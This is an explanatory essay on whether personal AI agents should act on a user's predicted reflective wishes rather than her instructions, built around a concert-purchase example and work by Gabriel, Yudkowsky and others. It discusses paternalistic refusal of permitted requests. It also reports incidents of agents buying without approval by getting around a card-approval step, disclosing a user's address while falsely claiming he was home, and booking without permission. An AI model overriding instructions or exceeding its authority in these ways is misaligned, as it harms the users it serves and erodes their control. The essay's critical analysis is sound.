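# Personal AI agents acting on a principal's predicted reflective wishes

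## What it means to act on a principal's reflective wishes

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, its principal, across many tasks, with access to her accounts and a lasting record about her. Because the agent spends money, sends messages and makes bookings, it needs a rule for working out what she wants. It can follow her current instructions, or it can follow a prediction of what she would endorse after reflection, for instance with more time to think or better information. The two rules usually lead to the same action, but they can conflict when she asks for something she would probably reject if she thought it over.

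Suppose Mara asks her agent in January to help her save $12,000 by December. At 11.40 pm on a Friday in October, she tells it to spend $900 on a concert weekend. Based on its records about her, the agent estimates a 70% chance that she would reject the purchase on reflection.

The agent could buy the weekend, since Mara gave the order, the money is hers, and nothing suggests that she misspoke. Or it could refuse because she would probably not want the purchase after sleeping on it. Such a refusal is an override, which means acting against a current instruction, or declining to carry it out, for the principal's own sake. The agent could also do something milder, such as asking her again or waiting until morning. If it does so because of the 70%, its guess about what she would want on reflection still influences its action.

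The instruction is what Mara tells the agent to do, as she means it now. Her reflective wish is what she would endorse after reflection under stated conditions, and her idealized self is the hypothetical Mara who has done that reflecting. The agent cannot consult her idealized self, so it uses a principal model, its stored or learned representation of Mara, to compute a predicted verdict. This verdict is an estimate, with a probability, of what her idealized self would say about a particular choice.

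If Mara saves evenly through the year, she puts away $1,000 a month, so the weekend costs her 90% of one month's savings, or 7.5% of the whole target. The loss would matter, but it wouldn't ruin the plan. The 70% is the chance that Mara would reject the purchase. The chance that she would want her agent to block it is probably lower, since people can regret how they spent their money and would still have resented anyone who stopped them.

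### What an agent can align with

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) examines what such a system should align with, mostly in the simple case of one person and one agent. It presents six candidates in order, each after the first addressing a fault in the one before it.

The lowest rung is the literal instruction. An agent that follows it buys Mara whatever matches her words, including a package with no way home if she forgot to mention the train. Gabriel objects that this is too literal, citing King Midas and an AI system that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners. The system was rewarded for a high score in training, and it got one by circling endlessly without ever finishing the race.

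An agent that follows intentions would book the weekend Mara had in mind, including the train. This takes a good deal of background knowledge about language, institutions and ordinary practice, and it may also take knowledge of her other plans. Gabriel, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, notes that intentions are usually parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go. Mara's savings goal is such a plan, and when she placed Friday's order she was either amending it or overlooking it. So even an agent that only serves her intentions has some reason to mention the goal before paying. If she says she knows and wants the tickets anyway, her intention is clear and the agent buys them. Gabriel objects to following intentions because a clear intention can still be irrational or misinformed.

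The next candidate is revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they do rather than what they say. Suppose Mara's records show four late-night ticket purchases in two years and no refunds. The agent would infer that she likes concerts more than she admits in January, and buy the ticket. Gabriel points to a technical problem with this approach that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy, which is that any observed behaviour would be optimal for a large set of goals. Mara might value live music above her savings, or she might value her savings more and have poor self-control near midnight. Her four purchases fit both explanations equally well, and more purchases of the same kind would not separate them. Gabriel adds that people also choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a habit of giving the near future far more weight than the later one, and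 that people who have had little can learn to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes up his list and describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, although existing systems rely heavily on preferences inferred from users' choices and clicks.

Mara's 70% belongs with informed preference, where the agent does what its principal would want, in Gabriel's phrase, "if I were rational and informed". By this standard, the agent leans against the purchase. But somebody has to correct the preferences that Mara actually shows, and nobody can observe the corrected preference to check whether the correction was right. Gabriel also draws on David Hume to point out that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, so a perfectly informed Mara may still want the concert. A reflective wish doesn't inherently favor saving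 either. It is close to Gabriel's informed preference but somewhat wider, because the conditions can include calm or a night's sleep as well as facts and logic.

Well-being, the fifth candidate, is what is best for Mara, whatever she would think of it. An agent guided by well-being could refuse her even if it were certain that her idealized self would endorse the weekend. Gabriel sees much to recommend this approach, because people disagree less about the core elements of a good life than about what is rational. His examples of those elements include security, social relationships and autonomy, which conflict in Mara's case. Keeping her savings would make her more secure, a weekend with friends would strengthen her relationships, and a refusal from her own software would take away some of her autonomy.

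Gabriel's last candidate is values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do as the individual or society defines it. He favours principles of this type because they can let the principal direct the agent within fixed limits. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Mara's concert harms nobody else, so an agent following Mill's principle would buy the tickets, as it would under Gabriel's first candidate.

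### Correcting a mistake and overriding a choice

Suppose the concert is on the 14th and Mara types "the 15th". An agent that asks her about the date, or books the 14th and tells her, departs from her words but does what she currently wants. The test is whether Mara, shown the discrepancy, would settle it at once without considering whether the trip is wise. The agent overrides her if she would answer its correction by saying she meant exactly what she typed, as she would with the $900 weekend.

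The case is less clear when the principal has a false belief. Mara may think the $900 covers the hotel when it does not. She means her order, but she might not give it if she knew the price of a room. The agent can tell her the price, and whatever she orders next is her present wish, better informed. The agent needs to predict what she would want only when it cannot reach her in time, or when it expects her to hear the facts and go ahead anyway. The savings goal is an example of the second situation, since Mara set it herself and a reminder may well not change her mind. Stopping her then would mean interfering with her choice for her own good, which philosophers call paternalism.

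Political theory has long drawn a similar distinction between delegates, who carry out the instructions of the people they represent, and trustees, who use their own judgment about what would serve those people. An agent that buys the tickets on command acts as Mara's delegate, and one that refuses under the well-being standard acts as her trustee. An agent that acts on a predicted reflective wish fits neither role exactly. It departs from Mara's instruction, as a trustee may, but it claims to follow a judgment of hers that she has not expressed, rather than its own judgment about what is good for her. This difference affects how Mara can hold the agent accountable. She can check a delegate's actions against her instructions and ask a trustee to defend his judgment, but to assess a predicted verdict she would have to examine the model that produced it, which she may never have seen.

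### The personal agents of autumn 2026

Several companies now offer agents that hold the kind of information needed to predict a principal's reflective wishes. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that turns a long-term goal into a plan and advances the work on its own. It makes unprompted suggestions and acts on details mentioned only once. Users begin by setting their life goals. In Global News' *Meta's AI agent Muse is stirring growing privacy fears. What to know* (2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says such systems "do not actually wait for your explicit instruction". Instinct, an agent from a startup of the same name, works through text messages and keeps running notes from its conversations so that preferences carry over, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*. According to company figures in a separate Hindustan Times article, about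 40% of Instinct's users connect a credit card within three weeks.

*ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. A month later, OpenAI began letting dots text some users unprompted. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that between assignments a dot does "proactive research" over read-only connections, which keep it from sending messages or acting without permission. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* explains that Google's Gemini Spark works in the background across Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other Google services and can run tasks on a recurring schedule.

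Information in a lasting profile can go out of date, and it isn't always clear when. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory partly by whether it stays current, and gives the example of a note about a birthday party next Saturday, which is out of date on Sunday. Mara's January goal has no expiry date before December. It is nine months old and she has never withdrawn it, so the agent has to decide how much it still counts.

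For now, the main safeguard is approval. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and Shivam reports that Spark also needs the user's consent for certain sensitive actions. Users of dots write rules for which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden. These safeguards protect people from purchases they do not want at the time, but they would not protect Mara's savings, because at 11.41 she would tap "approve". Neither Meta's launch statement nor OpenAI's note on dots describes an agent that turns down a purchase because the buyer may regret it.

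Safeguards meant to secure the principal's consent have also failed. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, said in an article in Mint that she had asked Instinct for alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned. Instinct picked a bikini and sent her a link to approve the purchase. She says that she did not approve it, and that the agent bought it anyway because the purchase used store credit, which did not trigger the approval step for credit cards. The agent also booked her a dinner during a trip to New York, on an evening when she says it knew she had other plans. She had to have it cancel the booking and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a person.

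Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. KSL reported that Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and falsely said that he was there, and the stranger turned up at the house late at night. Meta attributed the disclosure of the address to "always allow" permissions that Robb had granted at the start, but he had assumed that the agent would still check with him first. In Gabriel's terms, Muse acted within its permissions but did not follow Robb's intention. For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which also went against his instruction. Meta acknowledged the pricing error.

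The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* describes a third case, in which a Meta employee reported internally that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. It also quotes a Meta spokesman who called this and other examples "isolated incidents". He may be right that such incidents are rare, since these are individual reports, Muse has more than 10 million downloads, and Benning herself says Instinct works perfectly 90% of the time. OpenAI's tests of dots found some moderate-severity cases of agents exceeding what the user had authorized but no severe ones, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf*.

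In all three cases, the wish already existed. Benning knew whether she wanted the bikini, and asking her would have settled it. Predicting Mara's reflective wish is harder, because asking her at 11.40 pm would not reveal what she would think after reflection. The cases do not measure how well agents would do at this task. A purchase that bypasses an approval link is a fault in the permission system more than a misjudgment of anyone's taste. But such faults can affect predictions, because an unapproved purchase appears in the shopping history alongside the chosen ones, and the principal model will treat it as evidence of what the buyer likes unless someone marks it.

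### From a reflective wish to an act

To act on Mara's reflective wishes, an agent has to work through several steps, and an error in any of them carries into the next. First, someone has to define the idealized self. Mara on Saturday morning, Mara in December looking at her bank balance, and a Mara who knows every relevant fact may give three different verdicts, so a probability of 70% is meaningless until someone specifies whose verdict it refers to. The agent then has to predict that verdict from records that fit more than one account of what she wants.

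Correctly predicting that Mara will regret a purchase does not by itself give the agent permission to refuse it. In January she asked for help with saving, but she did not say that the agent could refuse her. If it does have some authority, it must still choose whether to refuse, buy the tickets or ask her. Refusing may lose her the tickets, and buying them may be impossible to undo because they may not be refundable. Asking her at midnight is a small interruption unless the agent does it every time.

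The agent also has to watch for how its own conduct changes Mara's behavior. If it blocks concerts for a year, she may stop asking for them, and her record will then look as if she prefers to save. Someone other than the agent has to check its model of her. Mara is the obvious person to do it, but she can dispute a wrong inference only if she can see it.

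## Which version of the principal counts as having reflected

An idealization is a procedure that starts with Mara as she is at 11.40 pm, changes some things about her while keeping others the same, and asks the resulting version of her a question. It may change her mood, how long she has to think, or what she knows, such as the price of the hotel. It may also remove a conflict among her wishes, like the one between Friday's order and January's goal, or give her experience she lacks, such as having already spent $900 on a weekend like this one.

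It is harder to list what should stay the same. The agent is trying to find out what Mara wants, so the procedure should not replace her wants with someone else's. But her wish to go to the concert comes from the late hour, the band, her friends' messages and a dull week at work. A designer therefore can't copy her goals across and change only her knowledge, as they could with a computer program that stores its goals in one place. If she calms down, some of the wish will go. The procedure may then have removed a distraction or part of what she cares about, and the agent could not tell which by measuring her mood.

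### Full information

The most demanding idealizations come from moral philosophers who wanted to define a person's good in terms of that person's own desires. On a full-information account, what is good for Mara is her informed preference, in Gabriel's sense, given every relevant fact. In one version, which resembles therapy, Mara vividly and repeatedly brings to mind whatever bears on her desire, such as the crowd, the last train home and the bank statement in December. The desire counts as rational if it survives this process, however foolish it seems to her agent, but if it fades, it depended on her not looking closely.

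This version gives odd results when the idealized self needs different things from the actual self. A fully informed Mara has no use for a reminder or a guidebook, and she may not care to hear a band whose every song she already knows. It would be absurd to conclude that the actual Mara should stay at home too. A refinement therefore treats the idealized self as an adviser. She considers what she would want her actual self to want, given that her actual self will still be tired, lack some facts and like that band.

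The agent needs to know what the idealized Mara would advise it to do for the actual Mara. The idealized Mara might say that she would not buy the tickets herself but still tell the agent to go ahead, because she knows how the actual Mara reacts to being refused, or because she thinks being short of money in December would teach her more than a blocked payment. The agent's 70% is only its estimate of the chance that the idealized Mara would reject the purchase.

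### Extrapolated volition for one person

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a future superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity, but it begins with one man's wishes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were.

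Becoming more like the person he wishes he were changes Fred more deeply than learning facts does. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve, supposedly to protect other people but really because he hates Steve. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The same step would favour Mara's savings only if she wishes she were more careful with money. She may instead wish she said yes to her friends more often.

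Much of the proposal concerns how to combine the volitions of billions of people. An agent with a single principal can drop that part, but it still has to allow for other people's influence on her. Yudkowsky objects to extrapolating the person someone would become "alone in a padded cell", and a realistic reflection for Mara would include talking to the friends who are going. Yudkowsky later set more demanding conditions in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it does, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control.

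The 2004 paper gives three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, so a 70% verdict has high spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Mara would resent having no tickets and also regret having them. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. It is short if she would readily agree once it was explained, medium if she would first need a long education, and long if she could make no sense of it.

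Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". By that rule, the agent may remind Mara what the weekend would do to her savings, but it must buy the tickets if she still wants them. Yudkowsky does not extend the rule to a genie that warns Fred about a deadly wish and then grants it, which he considers little better than shooting him, but Mara's weekend is not dangerous in that way.

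He also gives distant and uncertain selves more power to forbid actions than to require them. If our distant future selves will probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he sees little reason to fill our lives with it now, but good reason not to destroy the cheesecake that exists. This asymmetry seems to support blocking Mara's purchase, since the predicted verdict is that she would regret it. But the asymmetry makes sense only if blocking the purchase keeps her options open. If the concert sells out overnight, a refusal on Friday is as final as a purchase.

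### Values in place of verdicts

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, doubt that an agent should work from preferences, even corrected ones. A preference leaves out why someone chose, as with Mara's four late-night ticket purchases. They would have an agent represent its user's values instead, using the definition "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". These are the things a person attends to when making a choice that matters to her, and that she would stand by on reflection.

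Their example of a criterion that fails this test is acquiring wealth, because people want wealth for the sake of something else. Mara's $12,000 fails it too, so the agent would have to find out what the money is for. Perhaps she wants a deposit on a flat so that no landlord can make her move again, and perhaps she wants the concert because she sees these friends twice a year. The agent would then know that she values security and friendship, but it still couldn't decide about the tickets.

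Edelman and colleagues describe one working method, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case. One case was how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. Some participants first wanted it to tell her not to have one, citing the Bible. After reflection, they considered whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values would be wiser for a person to follow in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even when their own value did not win.

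That figure is about a group procedure and does not show whether the participants would have given the same values a month later, or whether an agent could use such values to decide about tickets. The interviewer's questions may also shape the answers, and Edelman and colleagues list how to distinguish moral help from subtle manipulation as an open problem. An advantage of their approach is that people can see each step they take. Under one theory they draw on, a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission. Mara could accept "spend on people before things" as an improvement on "spend less" and say what the old rule had missed.

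### Objections to the fully informed self

Full-information accounts face several objections, which are more serious for some decisions than for others. Suppose that knowing all the relevant facts includes knowing what it would be like to live each life open to you. Mara would then have to know how it feels to live for music and also how it feels to be indifferent to it. Part of being indifferent to music is not feeling its pull, so one mind cannot fully appreciate both lives at once. A defender can suggest that she live them in turn, forgetting each before she starts the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But when she looks back, she will have a particular temperament, which will affect how she compares the lives.

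This objection is a serious problem for a theory of what makes a whole life go well, but it matters much less for a prediction about $900, because most adults can imagine both a weekend away and a December with less money in the bank than planned well enough.

The order in which Mara learns things is a problem even for small decisions. She might look at her savings balance and then watch a clip from the band's last show, or the reverse. The information is the same, but what she sees first may affect how she judges the rest. Yudkowsky allows that different futures of the same Fred would probably design different AIs. An agent could try several orders and accept only a verdict that all of them produce. It would then reach no verdict in many cases, which seems better than reaching one that depends on an arbitrary order. If the agent relied on a single order, whoever chose that order, possibly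 the agent itself, might also be choosing the verdict.

Mara's fully informed self may also be too strange for its opinion to carry weight. No human brain could hold every relevant fact, so a being that could would hardly resemble her. It might tell her that the concert and the savings are both trivial compared with something she has no concept of. Having known far better lives, it might even think that none of her options matters much. Mara would by definition agree if she went through the same process, but that is true of any process that changes what people want, including brainwashing.

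Education is easy to tell from brainwashing when there is an independent answer to check. Someone who finishes a course believing that two and two make five has not learned arithmetic. But if Mara spends a month reading a forum about extreme frugality and comes to despise concerts, there may be no such answer to check her new attitude against. The forum may contain no falsehoods. She will say it opened her eyes, and her friends may say it brainwashed her.

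So we need a way to choose the right procedure. One general argument for full information is that a person who has it has nothing left to learn from the world, but Hume's point that full information is compatible with any goal applies here too. We could use Mara's current attitudes to choose the procedure, but any mistakes in them would affect the choice. Using her idealized attitudes would require idealizing them before we had chosen how to do so. Yudkowsky's formula contains this loop, since it calls for our wishes to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The loop might settle on a stable answer for some people, but nothing guarantees that it will.

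Much of this trouble disappears if the idealization is modest. Mara after a night's sleep does not have to hold several incompatible lives in her head, and nothing about her is alien. She will exist in nine hours, so the agent can observe her verdict, at least if the tickets are still on sale in the morning. Adding one missing fact is similarly easy to defend, because the agent can tell Mara the fact and see what she does.

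Even a modest idealization involves choices. Mara is calmer on Saturday morning, but someone who feels little about music at 9 am may misjudge what a concert is worth to her. The agent also has to decide which of hundreds of missing facts to supply. The best reason to prefer the morning verdict would be that Mara herself treats mornings as the time to settle such things. The verdict's authority would then come from her own practice. People differ in this, with some regretting what they did on impulse and others regretting invitations they thought about until it was too late.

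### The economists' version of the dispute

Economists usually judge whether people are better off by looking at what they choose. This is difficult when the same person makes opposite choices under conditions that differ in ways that seem irrelevant, such as the default option or the time of day. According to Edelman and colleagues, some welfare economists respond by leaving out choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction, while others try to "launder" preferences by correcting them for bias.

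The cautious form of this approach uses choices as evidence and discards as few of them as possible. If there were good reason to think late-night choices are unreliable, an economist could set aside Mara's Friday order and go by what she chooses in daylight. Without such a reason, both choices count, and the economist can say she is better off with one option than another only where her choices agree. Her choices about the tickets conflict, so the economist could not say whether she is better off with them.

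Preference purification is more ambitious, because it tries to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without any errors. Its critics object that this assumes each of us has an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, which psychological errors keep us from acting on. They see no evidence that such an agent exists. Mara's morning choices, like her midnight ones, come from her mood, her attention and her sense of what her friends are doing. If we remove these influences, we may find no purer preference left.

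This is a good objection to any agent that claims to have found what Mara "really" wants about everything, but it has little force against correcting a particular error. An agent that tells Mara the price leaves out the hotel assumes only that she would like to know, not that there is a hidden rational Mara. Edelman and colleagues conclude more broadly that such corrections need a standard from outside the preferences, because preferences don't determine what counts as full information or which conditions to exclude. Their own account also needs an outside standard, because somebody must decide which criteria of choice are merely instrumental.

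### An experiment on second thoughts

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, put the question to the choosers themselves. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered a series of rules for making decisions. Six were axioms, which decision theorists commonly treat as requirements of rational choice. For each rule, subjects could let the experimenters apply it for them or make the relevant choice themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their payment, so endorsing a rule meant giving up control over a choice about real money. The list also included a reversed version of each axiom, such as choosing C over A if you prefer A to B and B to C, to show how many subjects would agree to any rule.

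The subjects then chose among gambles with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken these gambles from earlier studies because people often break the axioms when choosing among them. Finally, each subject saw the rules she had endorsed beside the choices that broke them. She could change a choice, drop a rule, do both or change nothing.

One of their examples uses three gambles. The black one gives a 20% chance of $10, the white one a 20% chance of $7 and the gray one a 40% chance of $6. A subject picks black when all three are available but switches to gray when white is removed, even though white was worse than black. This breaks the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that an option chosen from three also be chosen from any two that include it.

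On average, about 85% of subjects endorsed an axiom, and about 10% endorsed a reversed one. Subjects who had endorsed an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not endorsed it, a difference small enough to be chance. In the 468 conflicts between an endorsed axiom and a choice, subjects changed the choice to fit the axiom 47% of the time, dropped the axiom in 13% of cases, left the conflict in place in 37% and made some other change in 3%.

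When people resolved a conflict, they usually sided with the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the subjects' own standards, but they don't claim this for violations in general. Some subjects may have changed their choices merely to comply, since those who had endorsed a reversed rule changed their choices to fit it in 20% of the conflicts. Tiredness may explain some of the remaining conflicts. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

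Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online study with 500 people on one axiom, independence, which requires that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble not change which one a person prefers. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its reverse equally often. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If careful thinking led people towards independence, one would expect the opposite pattern, though this is only a correlation.

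*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. It tested whether subjects corrected their choices to fit an axiom more often than to fit its reverse, and found a reliable difference for only two of the six axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Conflicts where subjects changed the choice to fit (Nielsen and Rehbeck) | Clearly more than for the reversed rule (Bayle and colleagues) |
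|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | An option chosen from three is also chosen from two | 78% of 63 | Yes |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 66% of 41 | Yes |
| Consistency | The same pair always gets the same choice | 79% of 52 | No |
| Branch independence | Swapping a part that two gambles share changes nothing | 55% of 22 | No |
| Independence | Mixing both gambles with the same third one changes nothing | 34% of 96 | No |
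| Stochastic dominance | A gamble with better odds of every higher prize wins | 29% of 194 | No |

The result for consistency is weak evidence either way, because it can be compared with only seven conflicts with the reversed rule. Bayle and colleagues also tested the axiom on irrelevant alternatives in a new online experiment with 451 Americans. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its reverse, compared with about 71% and 17% in the original laboratory experiment. The effect appeared again, but its size seems to depend heavily on the setting.

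When people leave violations of the independence axiom uncorrected, the reason matters for defining an idealized self. Bayle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people kept violating the axiom after hearing the arguments for it, and suggest that these people reject it. They also suggest that people miss their own violations of the more complicated axioms because those axioms are hard to apply. People who reject the axiom have reflected and disagree with the theorists, whereas those who miss their violations have not finished reflecting, and a more demanding idealization might change the result. Further teaching could help decide between these explanations, but it could also persuade people to accept the axiom. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both main experimental approaches involve some "education" or "preaching".

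These experiments test only one part of idealization, removing inconsistency. Participants didn't take a night to think over their decisions, and the stakes were small. Still, the results suggest that Mara's endorsement of her January goal is poor evidence that she will act on it. If the agent showed her the goal and the order side by side, she might change the order, abandon the goal or keep both.

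### Mara's order under three idealizations

Suppose the agent considers three versions of Mara. The first has slept and has the same facts as on Friday night, but it is 9 am and nobody is messaging her about the weekend. The agent's 70% chance of rejection applies to this version, so its best guess is that she would not buy.

The second Mara is still up at 11.40 pm, but she knows that the band announced that evening that this tour would be its last. The real Mara has not seen the news. She has followed the band since school, so the agent puts the chance that this second version would reject the weekend at 25%.

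The third Mara has asked herself what the savings and the weekend are for, and has looked for a plan that serves both. She finds that she mostly wants one evening with her friends, and that a Saturday-only ticket and a cheap room would cost $380 together. If she takes that out of October's $1,000, she can still reach $12,000 by saving $1,190 in each of the last two months, compared with $1,450 in each if she went for the full weekend. She would turn down the $900 order, so the correct yes-or-no prediction is "no", but she would be annoyed to wake up with no ticket at all.

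The agent could try to resolve the disagreement by averaging the two predictions. With equal weight on the Mara who has slept and the Mara who has heard the news, the chance of rejection is 47.5%, and it goes above 50% only if the Mara who has slept gets more than five-ninths of the weight. More data about Mara could improve the 70% and 25% estimates, but it could not by itself determine the weights, because they express a view about which version's judgment should count. Mara has the best claim to decide that, and she could have done so in January by telling the agent that, for decisions about money, she wants to be held to what she thinks the next morning.

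## How an agent predicts a verdict its principal has not reached

Suppose Mara did give that instruction in January, so the agent goes by what she thinks the next morning. At 11.40 pm it has to predict her answer from its records. Her purchases show what she chose, her goals show what she endorsed at a calmer time, and her returns and complaints show which choices she later rejected. Where the agent has too few records of her, it can use data from people who resemble her.

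### Building the 70%

The agent can start with Mara's past regrets, because they are the closest thing it has to the verdict it needs to predict. Say it finds 20 unplanned purchases of more than $100 that she made after 10 pm in the last two years. She regretted 12 of them, meaning she returned the item or told somebody she wished she hadn't bought it. The base rate of regret is therefore 60%, or odds of 3 to 2.

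The agent then adjusts for how this purchase differs from the average one. It clashes with a goal she had set, as did six of the 12 purchases she regretted (50%) and two of the other eight (25%). A clash is twice as common among the regretted purchases, so by Bayes' rule the odds of regret double to 3 to 1, or 75%. The weekend is also a plan with friends, as were seven of the regretted purchases (58%) and six of the others (75%). This multiplies the odds by seven-ninths, to 7 to 3, which gives the 70%.

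The result is sensitive to a single purchase. If three of the eight unregretted purchases had clashed with a goal instead of two, it would be 61%, and if only one had, it would be 82%. The calculation also treats the two features as independent, though Mara may mind a clash with her savings much less when her friends are involved.

When an agent has only a small sample of its principal's decisions, other people's records can make its estimate more reliable. Suppose that 40% of similar purchases by people like Mara ended in regret, and the agent gives this figure the weight of ten purchases of her own. The base rate becomes 16 in 30, and the same two adjustments bring the estimate to 64%. An agent that had known her for only a month would have to rely much more on other people's records.

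McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?*, imagine a system that predicts what treatment a patient would want. A woman is in a coma after a car accident, with almost no chance of cognitive recovery, and her doctor asks the system whether she would want artificial nutrition. Her profile lists her as strongly religious. In the system's database, 97% of strongly religious patients said they wanted life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances, and after weighing other factors the system reports 94% confidence that she wants it too. The example is invented and comes with no accuracy figures, but it shows how a system can be very confident about a person while relying mostly on what others said. Her being strongly religious would not reveal whether she belonged to the other 3%.

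The choice of comparison group matters at least as much for Mara. Her 20 purchases include shoes, a coat and four late-night concert tickets, and she returned none of the tickets. If the agent counted only tickets, it would find no regrets in four cases. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which puts the chance of regret at one in six, or 17%. But many tickets can't be returned, so the lack of refunds is weak evidence that she was glad she bought them. She may also have regretted one and told nobody.

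The record also leaves out purchases that Mara decided against. If she talked herself out of a festival last year and was miserable about it for a week, the record doesn't show it. An agent that relies on a count of regretted purchases is therefore biased towards refusing her.

### Choices made by someone who errs

An agent can count Mara's regrets without knowing why she has them, but to predict her verdict on a kind of decision she has never faced, it needs a model of what she values and how she goes wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, has mostly assumed that people choose the best option apart from random mistakes. This assumption fails when the mistakes aren't random. For example, someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit would appear to value smoking.

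*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds systematic errors into its model of how people choose. The simulated chooser may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. It may also discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome at delay *d* by 1 + *kd*, where a larger *k* means steeper discounting. The model adds noise by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(*α* × expected utility), so the chooser picks at random when *α* is zero and always takes the action it expects to be best when *α* is infinite.

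Hyperbolic discounting makes people reverse their plans. If a person's discount rate *k* is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to her now, so she takes $100 today instead. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she prefers the $110, because the two are worth $3.23 and $3.44 to her now. When the thirtieth day comes, she switches and takes the $100. With exponential discounting, where each day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion, she would never switch.

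People also differ in whether they foresee giving in to temptation. In one of the paper's examples, a "naive" chooser takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut store and gives in. A "sophisticated" chooser knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

Evans and colleagues infer preferences from actions with a program that considers a large set of possible people, each with her own preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and degree of foresight. The program uses the model to calculate how likely each person was to act as observed, then multiplies this by how plausible she was before the observation. In one case, somebody eats at the donut chain twice and at the café once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts. The 0.59 is not far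 above 0.5, and it rises if the modeller assumes in advance that people are less noisy.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain such routes, after showing them earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. The highest-rated explanations involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The program's inferences are therefore somewhat like people's, but this can't show that either are correct, because the walker is a figure on a grid and has no preferences to check them against.

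The same model can reproduce Mara's conflict. Suppose the weekend is worth 60 to her and she enjoys it as soon as she books, reaching her December target is worth 100, and *k* is 0.01 a day. In January, the weekend was about 270 days away and the target about 340, so their discounted values were 16 and 23, and she chose to save. On Friday night, the target is about 70 days away and its discounted value is 59, which is less than the weekend's 60, so she books.

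With these numbers, she would also book again at 9 am, since one night barely changes a delay of 70 days. Steep discounting can explain why Friday's order conflicts with January's goal, but it gives the agent no reason to expect Mara to reject the order on Saturday morning. The agent can be right about this weakness and still be wrong about when she will get over it. To predict a rejection on Saturday, it would have to believe that something else led her to order by mistake, such as tiredness or pressure from her friends' messages.

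The discount rate depends as much on the modeller's choices as on Mara. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that anyone inferring a person's goals from behaviour must either assume a discount rate or fit one, and that a fitted rate may be more an artifact of the method than a value the person holds.

### More behaviour does not separate values from errors

Mara's ticket purchases already fit more than one account of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour alone could separate her values from her mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour with whatever skill or bias the person has. The agent sees only the behaviour, so any pair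 of *p* and *R* that produces it is a possible explanation.

If *R* scores buying the tickets at 1 and keeping the money at 0, a Mara who always does what scores highest on *R* buys the tickets. A second Mara has the opposite values, −*R*, so she scores buying at −1, but she buys too because she always does what scores lowest by her own values. The two act alike in every situation, since the lowest score on −*R* is the highest on *R*. A third Mara could have no preferences at all and buy from fixed habit.

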